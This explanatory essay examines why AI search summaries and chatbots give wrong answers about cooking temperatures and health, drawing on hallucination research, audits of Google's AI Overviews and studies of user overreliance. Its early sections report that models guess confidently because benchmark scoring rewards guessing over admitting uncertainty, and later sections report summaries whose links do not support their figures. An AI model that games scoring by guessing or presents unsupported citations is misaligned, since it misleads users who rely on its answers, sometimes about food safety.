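*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an influential paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at OpenAI, traces this habit of confident error to how developers train language models and then how they score them. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

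In the first phase of training, called pretraining, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training text. Kalai and colleagues compare this with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. A model that generates only valid statements must, in effect, be able to recognise them, so difficulty in recognising them limits how accurate the model can be. They prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

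The misclassification rate is how often the model mislabels statements when it is used to sort an equal mix of valid and false ones. The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of possible valid statements divided by the number of possible false ones. For a birthday it is 1/364, because there is one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the actual frequencies, and it is usually small after pretraining.

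Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't tell true ones from false ones unless it has seen them. The paper estimates that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong after pretraining. Large models rarely make mistakes about facts that appear often, such as Einstein's birthday.

Like Einstein's birthday, the 165°F temperature for chicken is repeated constantly on the web, so the argument about pretraining gives little reason to expect a modern model to get the plain question wrong. It gives more reason to distrust details that few pages contain, such as a hold time for goose. The proof also assumes that the training text is free of errors, but the web's cooking advice contains some.

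Developers then train the model further, partly to stop it from inventing things, and compare it with other models on standard tests. Kalai and colleagues argue that these tests encourage guessing, because most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 40% chance of being right about the hold time for goose, guessing earns it 0.4 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Guessing scores higher on average even when the chance of being right is 1%.

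They propose stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its formula.) If a model has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is then p − 3(1 − p) points.

| Chance of being right | Guess, no penalty | Guess, 3-point penalty | "I don't know" |
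|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −1.40 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

With the penalty, guessing raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 75% sure, so a model that is 40% sure about the goose will score better on average by admitting that it doesn't know.

The authors examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing made-up information. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a shorter post about the paper, shows how misleading accuracy alone can be. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the remaining 52%. The older model was two percentage points more accurate, but it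 was wrong almost three times as often. If each correct answer added a point and each wrong one subtracted a point, the older model would score −51 per hundred questions and the newer one −4.

Search helps, but it doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When the retrieved pages don't settle the question, guessing still scores better under ordinary grading than admitting uncertainty. This is a reason to doubt Google's suggestion that retrieval mostly prevents made-up answers.

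The argument shows that guessing is rewarded, but not how much of a given model's guessing is due to that reward. Another possible cause, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), is that the people who rate answers during training often prefer a confident, fluent reply to a hedged one. Changing how tests are scored would not change that preference.

Some newer tests penalize guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), for example, scores a wrong answer below an abstention. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four prominent older benchmarks still give no credit for declining to answer. But all four date from 2019 to 2021, and the leading models now score close to the maximum on them, so they probably influence developers less than they once did.

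Training can also directly reward a model for declining to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, especially in larger models.

Stating a confidence target may not be enough, however. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on twelve versions of four small open models. With a target of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, the models declined slightly less often when the target rose from 50% to 90%, although a higher target should have made them decline more. They seem to have responded to the option of abstaining without weighing their chance of being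 right against the target.

Larger models did better in a 2026 case study by Kalai's group, which Moon summarizes. Four leading models declined to answer more often as the target rose, but at targets of 75% and 90%, each still scored worse than a model that declined every question would have.

A system that declines to answer too often is useless. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, found that GPT-5-Mini refused about half its questions. But declining more often can also reduce wrong answers without reducing correct ones. Two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave acceptable descriptions in 38.8% of cases. Llama declined more of the rest, so 30% of its responses were wrong, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. The paper recommends that a model that declines should also tell the user where to find reliable information. That would work well for cooking temperatures,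 because an official chart covers most of the foods people ask about.

Kalai and colleagues also point out that a system could avoid ever inventing an answer by answering a fixed set of questions from a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else. A search engine could do this for the foods on the official chart. It would then tell the cook with the goose breast at 150°F that it doesn't know, rather than invent a time.

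### Attaching links

The links shown with the answer about the chicken thighs may not be the sources of its figures. According to PPC Land, Google says that its models identify more supporting pages while the answer is being written. A summary could take 155°F from half a recipe and link to an official page that gives 165°F. A cook who saw the agency's name but didn't open the page would think the agency recommended 155°F.

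The Gallaghers complained in December 2025 that recipes under their name carried incorrect links, or no link to their own page. A day earlier, Google had announced more links within AI Mode's answers, with short explanations of why each might be worth visiting. These links are easier to follow, but they don't ensure that the linked page contains the number shown beside the link. To ensure that, the system would have to compare each claim with the linked text before showing the answer.

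### Types of wrong temperature

For the cook, whether a temperature is too high or too low matters more than where the mistake came from. Too low a temperature, or too short a time, can leave dangerous bacteria alive, while too high a temperature usually just dries out the meat. All the answers in this table are made-up examples, and they assume a cook in the United States unless they name another country.

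| Type of error | Constructed example | How it could arise | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd number | "Chicken thighs are ready at 95°F." | A joke page, or a guess | Risk of illness |
| Another food's number | "Cook ground turkey to 145°F and rest it for three minutes." | An extract without its row label | Risk of illness |
| Missing hold time | "Chicken from a water bath is safe at 140°F." | An extract or answer that omits the minutes | Risk of illness |
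| Celsius and Fahrenheit confused | "Cook chicken to 74°F." | A unit changed in writing | Risk of illness |
| Oven temperature given as internal | "The middle of a roast chicken should reach 375°F." | A misread question | Dry or burnt meat |
| Temperature for taking meat off the heat given as final | "Carve a chicken as soon as it reaches 155°F." | An extract that stops before the rest | Some risk of illness |
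| Outdated figure | "A whole turkey must reach 180°F." | An old page | Dry meat |
| Another country's rule | "In Britain, pork chops are safe at 63°C after three minutes' rest." | An American page | Risk of illness by British standards, none by American ones |

The ground turkey answer gives the temperature and rest time meant for a pork chop, 145°F and three minutes. At 145°F, lean turkey needs 1.5 minutes for each tenfold reduction in *Salmonella*, so three minutes leaves about one bacterium in a hundred alive. Cooking a pork chop to the 165°F meant for poultry would only make it dry.

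The water-bath answer is more incomplete than false, because chicken with 7% fat is safe at 140°F only after its center has been at that temperature for 29 minutes. If the cook takes it out after five minutes, the reduction is about 5 / (29/7), or 1.2 logs, and roughly one bacterium in 16 survives.

A cook would probably notice that 74°F is only as warm as a heated room. A mistake in converting a temperature difference is harder to spot. Suppose a recipe says to take chicken out 10°F below 165°F, which is 155°F. If a summary changes this to 10°C below 74°C, the result is 64°C, or about 147°F. By the formula for lean chicken, the hold time for a 7-log reduction rises from about 45 seconds to five minutes at the lower temperature.

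The center of a chicken can't reach 375°F while it is still moist, because water boils at 212°F. A cook who waited for a reading of 375°F would burn the bird. The opposite mistake, setting the oven to 165°F, is the unsafe one because the meat could spend hours at temperatures where bacteria grow.

Treating the temperature for taking meat off the heat as the final temperature is riskier when that temperature is lower. Lean chicken must stay at 155°F for 44 seconds to be safe, and a thick piece may well stay that hot for long enough before the cook starts carving. At 145°F it needs 8.4 minutes, so carving it immediately would not leave enough time.

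Cooking poultry and pork to outdated American temperatures would mostly just dry out the meat, as would cooking a whole chicken to Canada's recommended temperature. Old pages that omit the resting time for a steak or roast are riskier. The current American advice for pork is also riskier by British standards.

Readers often can't tell from the number alone which error produced it. An answer of 145°F for chicken could be the figure for pork, a water-bath temperature given without its time, or the temperature at which a recipe said to take the meat off the heat.

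## How often the answers are wrong, and compared with what

In the second round of the best-known test of AI Overviews, 91% of the answers were right. The New York Times commissioned the test from Oumi, an AI start-up, using questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google was using a Gemini 2 model, and again in February 2026, after the change to Gemini 3. In the first round, 85% of the answers were right, according to *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article.

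### How Oumi marked the answers

According to Oumi, a program typed each question into Google, opened the full Overview and took a screenshot, which another program turned into text. If no Overview appeared, the first program waited a minute and tried again. It also followed the links and saved the passages they pointed to. Oumi dropped any question for which it couldn't find every linked passage, so the percentages are probably based on fewer than 4,326 answers.

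Two language models graded the Overviews. One, which Oumi calls GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another, compared each Overview with SimpleQA's reference answer. The other, Oumi's own HallOumi++, decided sentence by sentence whether the linked passages supported the Overview's claims. People then checked a small sample of these decisions by hand, and Oumi used the error rates they found to estimate how far off its results might be. On 25 accurate Overviews, few for a study of this size, they found no false positives from HallOumi and about 3% false negatives.

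Judging whether an answer is correct is fairly easy when the reference answer is a single date. Google's Overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the correct year is 1986. Judging whether the linked passages support an answer is harder, because a passage may support only part of a sentence. The Overviews did much worse on support than on correctness. In February, the linked passages supported 67% of claims, and only 39% of Overviews were both correct and fully supported.

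Between October and February, the share of Overviews that were correct rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of those correct answers containing something that their links didn't fully back rose from 37% to 56%. The share of all Overviews that were both correct and fully supported therefore fell from about 54% (0.85 × 0.63) in October to 40% (0.91 × 0.44) in February, which is close to Oumi's 39%. An Overview could also be wrong when it linked to the right page. One linked to the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists Yo-Yo Ma among its members, but claimed that there was no record of his induction.

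Oumi's figures may understate how many claims are supported. Oumi compared each claim with the linked passage, so a claim could count as unsupported when the evidence for it was elsewhere on the same page. The public version of HallOumi also seems too strict. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, checked 100 of its decisions by hand and disagreed with 19, in 16 cases because they thought the page did support the statement. Oumi used a newer version, which may be better.

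The 91% figure, on the other hand, overstates the Overviews' accuracy, because it covers only the fact that the question asked for. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes an answer that gave the baseball player Dick Drago's correct age at death but the wrong date. Under Oumi's rules, that answer is correct if the question was about his age. An Overview that gave 165°F for chicken and a made-up hold time would also count as correct if the question was about the temperature.

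### Google's objections

Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers and that its questions aren't what people search for. Google prefers its own version of the test, which keeps about a quarter of the questions and has fact-checked answers.

Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3% of each other on the two versions. It also questioned whether anyone should have to test Google's product on Google's own questions. But even a three-point difference would matter, because the measured error rate is only 9%. If faulty reference answers accounted for three of those points, the real error rate would be 6%, a third lower. Oumi's reply also does not answer the second objection, because Google's version is a selection of the same trivia questions.

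Both companies have a stake in the results. Oumi sells tools for building models like HallOumi, and advertises them in its article about the study. But Google's own figures don't contradict Oumi's error rate of 9% for Overviews. Google found that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time without search, and said that Overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results.

The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that Oumi's study also didn't test whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary search results, which contain errors too.

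### Tens of millions of errors an hour

News reports used the error rate to estimate the total number of wrong answers. Google handles 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. TechSpot took a tenth of that to get more than 57 million wrong answers an hour, which wrongly assumes that every search produces a summary. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) put the total at up to 225 billion a year, which is what a 9% error rate would give if half of all searches produced a summary.

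The calculation is

wrong summaries per hour = searches per hour × share with a summary × error rate

and the result depends almost entirely on the last two numbers.

| Share of searches with a summary | Error rate | Wrong summaries per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 57 million |
| 50% | 9% | 26 million |
| 20% | 9% | 10 million |
| 20% | 1% | 1.1 million |

The 20% is Penske Media's allegation about searches that lead to its own sites, and the 1% is made up to show the effect of easier questions. Nobody outside Google knows the right values. Many searches also aren't factual questions, such as when someone types a shop's name to find its website. Popular questions count once for every person who asks them, so Google's accuracy on those affects the total far more than its accuracy on rarely asked questions, such as the opening date of a museum.

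Even the lowest figure in the table is a lot of wrong answers. But a cook needs to know how likely the answer to one particular question is to be wrong, and the total doesn't show that.

### Why trivia can't give an error rate for cooking

SimpleQA is harder than its name suggests. According to The Decoder, it uses questions that at least one AI model had already failed, and OpenAI designed it for models working without internet access.

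Selecting questions in this way raises the error rate. Suppose a model gets 20 of 1,000 cooking questions wrong, and a tester keeps only those 20. A newer model that gets 10 of the 20 right, and still answers the other 980 correctly, will be wrong on 50% of the test but only 1% of the original questions. SimpleQA is less extreme, but nobody can convert its 9% into an error rate for the questions people normally ask.

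The 9% figure is almost certainly too high for the plain question about chicken, since models rarely get such well-known facts wrong, but it could be too low for less common questions. A SimpleQA question has one short answer that is right for everyone, while a cooking temperature depends on the meat, the time and sometimes the country. A judge that only looked for "145°F" in an answer about steak would accept one that left out the three-minute rest.

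The figures are also getting old. The Decoder reports that a later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a hallucination rate 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. Those tests covered the model alone, so they don't show how much the Overviews improved.

### Tests on health questions

Health questions are a better guide to cooking questions than trivia is, because the right answer often depends on the circumstances and a wrong one can hurt somebody. In the newest test, Agnoli and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI collection meant to be realistic, and were much longer than most searches, with a median of 31 words. For each question, physicians had listed what a good answer should contain and, often, what it should avoid. Google showed an Overview for 96.4% of the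 questions, and GPT-4.1 marked the answers against the physicians' lists.

Where the physicians' list included a general check for false information, 93.4% of the Overviews passed it. However, 22.2% of the Overviews made a specific inaccurate or harmful claim when the physicians had named one to avoid. The general check missed many of these mistakes, since 28% of the Overviews that passed it contained one.

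The measured error rate therefore depends heavily on what the marker is looking for. The same would be true of cooking answers. A marker told only to find errors might miss the error in "Cook chicken to 145°F and rest it for three minutes", but one told to watch for pork temperatures given for chicken would notice it.

Missing information was a bigger problem than false statements, accounting for 89% of the points that the Overviews lost on accuracy. The Overviews referred people to care appropriately in 94.9% of the 413 emergency questions. Support was again poor after a correction for HallOumi's strictness, with the linked pages backing an estimated 56.7% of the claims that could be checked, give or take about 12 percentage points. Overviews without links scored about as well on accuracy and completeness as those with links.

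The low scores for completeness are partly unfair, because the questions were not typical searches and the physicians' lists suit longer answers than Google gives. The main conclusions held when the researchers repeated the analysis with the shorter questions.

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined Google's answers to 1,508 queries about baby care and pregnancy, mostly from a public log of Bing searches. Human reviewers marked most aspects of the answers. Google showed an Overview for 84% of the queries and a featured snippet for 33%. When both appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent with each other a third of the time. This isn't an error rate, because it doesn't show which of the two was wrong. Only 11% of the Overviews included a medical safeguard, such as advice to see a doctor.

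The Guardian's investigation of January 2026, which followed complaints from health groups and charities, looked for failures and did not measure how often they occur. It found that a Google AI Overview had told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. According to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm*, this is the opposite of what patients should do, and could make it harder for them to tolerate chemotherapy or surgery. Another search, for the normal range of liver blood tests, returned many numbers without allowing for the patient's sex or nationality. Like a cooking temperature given without naming the meat, these numbers may be right for some readers, but readers can't tell whether the numbers apply to them.

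### Tests on chatbots

Two studies of chatbots give very different impressions, mainly because they used different questions. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues collected 888 answers to 222 questions between September and December 2024. These were ordinary search-engine questions, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever. Physicians judged 21.6% of the answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be problematic, 27.5% from Gemini 1.5 Flash, 31.5% from GPT-4o and 43.2% from Meta's Llama, mostly version 3.1. They rated between 5% and 13% of each chatbot's answers as unsafe. Only one physician marked each answer, so a different panel might have reached somewhat different figures.

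Many of the dangerous answers would have been fine for someone else. Several chatbots suggested giving water to a constipated or congested child without first getting the child's age. That is good advice for a six-year-old, but it can kill a young infant. The most common fault in the study was failing to get information that would change the answer.

The other study, in *BMJ Open*, used questions designed to push chatbots towards misinformation, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. In February 2025, the researchers put 50 questions to each of five chatbots: Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok. Of the 250 answers, experts rated 49.6% as problematic, including 19.6% as highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and worst on nutrition, the closest of the five subjects to cooking.

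The researchers acknowledge that their method may have overstated how often problems occur in normal use. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 49 highly problematic answers. Only about nine came from closed questions, the type that includes "What temperature should chicken reach?" and often has a single correct answer.

All these chatbots are now several versions out of date, so their error rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. The same is true of the five chatbots that Consumer Reports tested in 2024, when it compared their advice on household health and safety with that of its own experts. KSAT's *Should you ask AI health questions?* (2024) describes one of the questions, how many carbon monoxide detectors a home needs. Gemini's answer had a slight error.

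### A test for cooking temperatures

No published study seems to have asked current AI systems ordinary questions about cooking temperatures and checked the answers against an official chart. The closest study is *Investigating the Readability and Quality of AI Systems to Trending Questions* (2026), in which Demirsoy and Dikici put the 15 most frequent searches about food poisoning to Google, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Mistral. Two experts scored Google's answers at 30 and 34 on DISCERN, a scale for health information, and DeepSeek's at 74 and 75. Demirsoy and Dikici conclude that Google's information is potentially misleading, but they note that DISCERN doesn't verify accuracy. It measures qualities such as balance and clarity, so a short, correct answer could score badly. *Does ChatGPT Get Food Safety?* (Verburg-Hamlett, 2024) did test food-safety knowledge, but for small businesses writing their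 safety plans.

The missing test would be easy to run. The questions should come from real searches and cover every food on the official chart, including some questions whose answers need a hold time, such as those about chicken kept at 150°F. Testers should repeat each search over several days, because Google can give a right answer and a wrong one to the same question seconds apart. They should also search from more than one country, mark each answer by that country's rules, and save the ordinary search results to see what a cook would have found without the summary.

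Marking answers about cooking temperatures would be simpler than marking medical ones. For poultry in the United States, a marker can use the official tables to check whether following an answer exactly would achieve a 7-log reduction in *Salmonella*. If it would, the answer passes. The results should list outdated but safe answers, such as 180°F for a whole turkey, separately.

The test needs a few hundred questions to be informative. If 1% of answers are unsafe, the chance of 30 safe answers in a row is 0.99^30, or 74%, so a perfect score on 30 questions would be very weak evidence that the rate is below 1%. The chance of 300 in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If a system answered 300 different questions safely, its real rate of unsafe answers would probably be below 1% for questions of that kind.

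### Cookbooks, blogs and videos

Human sources have done poorly when researchers tested them this way. Levine, Chaifetz and Chapman (2017), in *Evaluating food safety risk messages in popular cookbooks*, checked 29 popular cookbooks and found 1,497 recipes in which a cook could usefully measure the food's temperature. Only 123 of them (8.2%) gave an end temperature, and 89 of those were correct. According to NC State, where two of the authors worked, a similar study 25 years earlier had found much the same.

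*The Missing Ingredient* (Morrison and Young, 2019) covered 479 recipes with meat, poultry or fish from 50 popular recipe blogs. Of these, 79 gave an end temperature, and 48 of those (60.8%) were correct. *Recipes for Determining Doneness in Poultry Do Not Provide Appropriate Information* (Chambers, Godwin and Terry, 2018) covered 474 chicken and turkey recipes, mostly from cookbooks. A third gave a temperature, and 73% of those met the official minimum of 165°F.

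| Recipes | Number | Gave an end temperature | Correct, of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular cookbooks | 1,497 | 8.2% | 72% |
| Recipe blogs, all meat and fish | 479 | 16.5% | 61% |
| Recipe blogs, poultry only | 165 | 26.1% | 81% |
| Poultry recipes from all sources | 474 | 33.5% | 73% |

The 61% for blogs overstates their danger. For whole birds, 15 of the 16 temperatures were correct, and for poultry pieces 20 of 27. The worst results were for beef, veal and lamb, where only one of 11 was correct. Morrison and Young marked any temperature below the official one as wrong, even if the recipe included a rest. A recipe for a rare steak was therefore marked wrong, although British advice would allow it. Some bloggers knew the official figure and argued against it because they thought meat tasted better at a lower temperature.

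The errors in the poultry study are more worrying. Chambers and colleagues report that 9.1% of recipes gave too low a temperature. This fits their other figures only if it means 9.1% of all 474 recipes. In that case, about 27% of the recipes that gave a temperature for chicken or turkey gave one below 165°F. Some of these temperatures may have been safe with a long enough hold time, but the researchers didn't assess that.

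Videos are no better. *Food Safety Information in Produce Washing and Cooking Doneness Videos on TikTok* (Achireko and Young, 2026) covers 100 videos found in 2024 and 2025: 38 about checking whether meat or poultry was done and 62 about washing fruit and vegetables. Across both subjects, 76 videos contained something that conflicted with official guidance. Videos that more users had saved were more likely to contain such conflicts.

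These results weaken one argument against search summaries, that they are replacing reliable sources. If a current Overview gives the right temperature for chicken 95% of the time, which is a guess, it does better than the recipes in all three studies. It also gives a temperature where most recipes give only a cooking time or a description of the color. Chambers and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost 30% of the cooks who didn't use a thermometer undercooked either a chicken breast or turkey patties.

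The argument against relying on AI summaries is stronger for someone who would otherwise have opened an official chart, because a summary can at best repeat the chart correctly. In the study by Agnoli and colleagues, Google's ordinary results for health questions included more government and academic pages than the AI Overviews cited, while the Overviews relied more on commercial health sites. The difference in quality was small but favored the ordinary results. If cooking searches follow the same pattern, summaries may help people who would have trusted a random recipe and harm some who would have clicked on the government's page.

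### Documented injuries

At least one person has come to serious harm after following dietary advice from a chatbot. In a 2025 case report in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, doctors described a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they couldn't tell exactly what the chatbot had advised. When they asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its suggestions included bromide, with no specific health warning.

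Other cases rest on weaker evidence. Draelos and colleagues collected several from news reports and social media, including that of an elderly man whose treatment was delayed because ChatGPT falsely reassured him during a transient ischemic attack (a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain). They also list people who credit ChatGPT with a correct diagnosis that doctors had missed. OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, covers the Guardian's findings and cites experts who warn that such errors could worsen patients' health, but they don't identify an injured patient.

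None of the studies above links an illness to a cooking temperature from an AI system. They were unlikely to find such a link, because the researchers marked answers and didn't follow the people who read them. Such an illness would also be hard to trace. Food poisoning often starts a day or more after the meal, and by then the cook may not remember where the temperature came from. Investigators could link the 2005 illnesses to stuffed chicken breasts because many households had bought the same product. An illness in a family that undercooked one chicken after reading a wrong summary would look like any other isolated case of *Salmonella*.

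## Why readers miss the error, and what warnings and links change

People look up a cooking temperature because they don't know it, so a wrong one is hard for them to notice. To reject 102°F for chicken without a chart, a cook must already have a rough idea of the right figure. An answer of 145°F is much harder to reject because it is the correct US figure for a pork chop, and the cook may well have seen it before.

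Even obvious mistakes don't stand out much. In an experiment reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either correct or wrong, about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong plant answer recommended watering a snake plant every day. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, when the right one is 100 mg. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63.

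The drug dose is the closest of the three to a cooking temperature, because a wrong number for either looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the right one. Participants were somewhat more skeptical of the medical answers, but a cook may not be as skeptical of an answer about chicken. In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users, Warren and colleagues asked when it would be important to know that a chatbot wasn't confident. 79% considered it important for health advice, and 59% for everyday needs such as recipe ideas. A wrong answer about how hot chicken must get can make someone ill, even though the question sounds like one about recipes.

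### What people do when a summary appears

People rarely click the links in Google's AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses browsing records from March 2025 for 900 American adults who agreed to be tracked. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 18% produced an AI summary. When a results page had a summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a link inside the summary in 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

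Summaries may not have caused all of that difference. Google showed one for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who asks a question may want only a number, so even without a summary they would click less than someone looking for a particular website. Pew also had to repeat the searches in April to see which produced summaries, so it probably misclassified some.

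The 1% figure is harder to dismiss. Pew looked for only the first three links in each summary, but even if it missed half the clicks, the true figure would be 2%. So very few readers would notice if the linked page gave a different temperature.

People describe themselves as more careful than this. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, only 39 of the 1,000 respondents said they never verified a chatbot's answers, and reviewing the sources was among the most common methods. The two results are compatible, since a person who checks one answer in fifty can truthfully say they sometimes check. Not clicking also doesn't prove that someone believed the summary, because they may have already known the answer or not cared much.

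### Choosing a car with a language model

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment involving a mistake much like giving the pork temperature for chicken. The researchers asked 90 people to choose cars for a delivery business. In each of five rounds, participants compared two cars and had to pick the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Some used a search tool built on the language model GPT-3.5, and the others used an ordinary search engine.

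The researchers chose the last pair of cars because the model tended to get it wrong. The model gave a Toyota 4Runner's actual cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task required the space with the seats folded down.

In the first four rounds, the two groups chose correctly about equally often, 95% of the time with the model and 92% with ordinary search. People using the model took about half as long, 1.6 minutes per choice instead of 3.4. In the last round, 93% of the people using ordinary search still chose correctly, but only 47% of those using the model did.

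Of the 51 people using the model, 30 asked it a single question in that round. All 23 who got a wrong answer chose the wrong car, while the seven who got a right answer chose the right one. Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked about it again, although it was suspiciously small for such a large vehicle. Afterwards, the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable, and the model's users enjoyed theirs more.

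The seven people who got a right answer from one question did so because they had worded it differently, not because they had spotted a mistake. Most of the 23 had pasted in the researchers' instructions. The later version of the paper, *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), explains that the tool always gave the same answer to the same wording, so repeating the question verbatim would not have helped.

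The experiment shows how people behaved when a fluent tool that had worked well for them gave them a plausible wrong number. The 47% doesn't measure how often people go wrong with language models in general, because the researchers picked a question that the model was likely to fail, and because GPT-3.5 is long out of date.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They tested for it with puzzles that have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

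In three experiments with 1,372 people, participants could consult a version of ChatGPT while solving puzzles. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious but wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it gave the right answer and 31.5% when it gave the wrong one. They rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

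Participants who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong advice about 80% of the time, but that figure exaggerates its influence. Many would have given the same wrong answer anyway, since people without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, because the researchers randomly assigned who had access to the chatbot and when it would be wrong.

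In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, but still followed it more than half the time. The researchers combined the money with the feedback, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.

Checking an answer is harder for a cook than for these participants, who could work out the price of the ball with a little arithmetic. A cook can't work out by reasoning alone that chicken needs 165°F, so a warning that makes the cook reconsider an answer is useful only if the cook then looks up the temperature.

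### When not checking is reasonable

Overreliance means accepting a system's wrong answer when a check would have revealed the error. Someone who accepts a right answer without checking behaves the same way, but loses nothing and saves time. Shaw and Nave point out that deferring to a system that performs better than you can be the best choice.

Their own results can be used to show this. If the chatbot is wrong on a share f of the puzzles, people with access to it should solve

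(1 − f) × 71.0% + f × 31.5%

of them. With f at 9%, the error rate that Oumi measured for AI Overviews on trivia, this comes to 67%, well above the 45.8% that people managed alone. The chatbot would have to be wrong about 64% of the time before they did worse with it than without it. The calculation assumes that people would treat a more accurate chatbot in the same way, which may not be true, but the margin is large. Many of these people would rely on the chatbot too much and still be better off for having it.

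How much trust is reasonable depends on the question. A cook who gets correct temperatures for chicken, ground beef and pork chops can sensibly conclude that the system is good at common questions about meat. But it would be a mistake to trust its hold time for a goose breast as much, because the model may have guessed it.

People may also stop checking after a tool has given them good answers. In a second experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, the tool was reliable for two rounds and then made errors in the third. In the group that saw plain answers, 19 people asked for the whole comparison in a single question in both the second and third rounds. All 19 got a correct answer in the second round and a wrong one in the third. Only two of them asked a useful follow-up question in either round. The experiment had no group whose tool made mistakes from the start, so it isn't certain that the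 earlier good answers made people careless.

People do react strongly when someone tells them about a mistake. Warren and colleagues had participants judge the chatbot's answer, then told them whether it was correct. Among participants who had seen some indication of the chatbot's confidence, trust fell by 1.4 points on the five-point scale if the answer was wrong and rose by less than half a point if it was right.

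Cooks rarely find out that a temperature was wrong. Chicken cooked to 145°F may make nobody ill, because not every piece carries dangerous bacteria. If someone does get ill, the illness is hard to trace to one meal. A wrong temperature can therefore seem to have worked, which can make the cook trust the next AI answer more.

### Longer answers and explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people can judge an answer from the way it is written. They asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was right, using questions difficult enough that most participants had to go by the model's explanation. The researchers also measured the model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its answer, but didn't show it to participants.

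People overestimated how often the models were right, and were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than they would have been using the models' own probabilities. Longer explanations made them more confident, though the answers were no more accurate. A paragraph on juices, resting and carryover heat could therefore make an answer of 145°F for chicken more convincing without giving any evidence for it.

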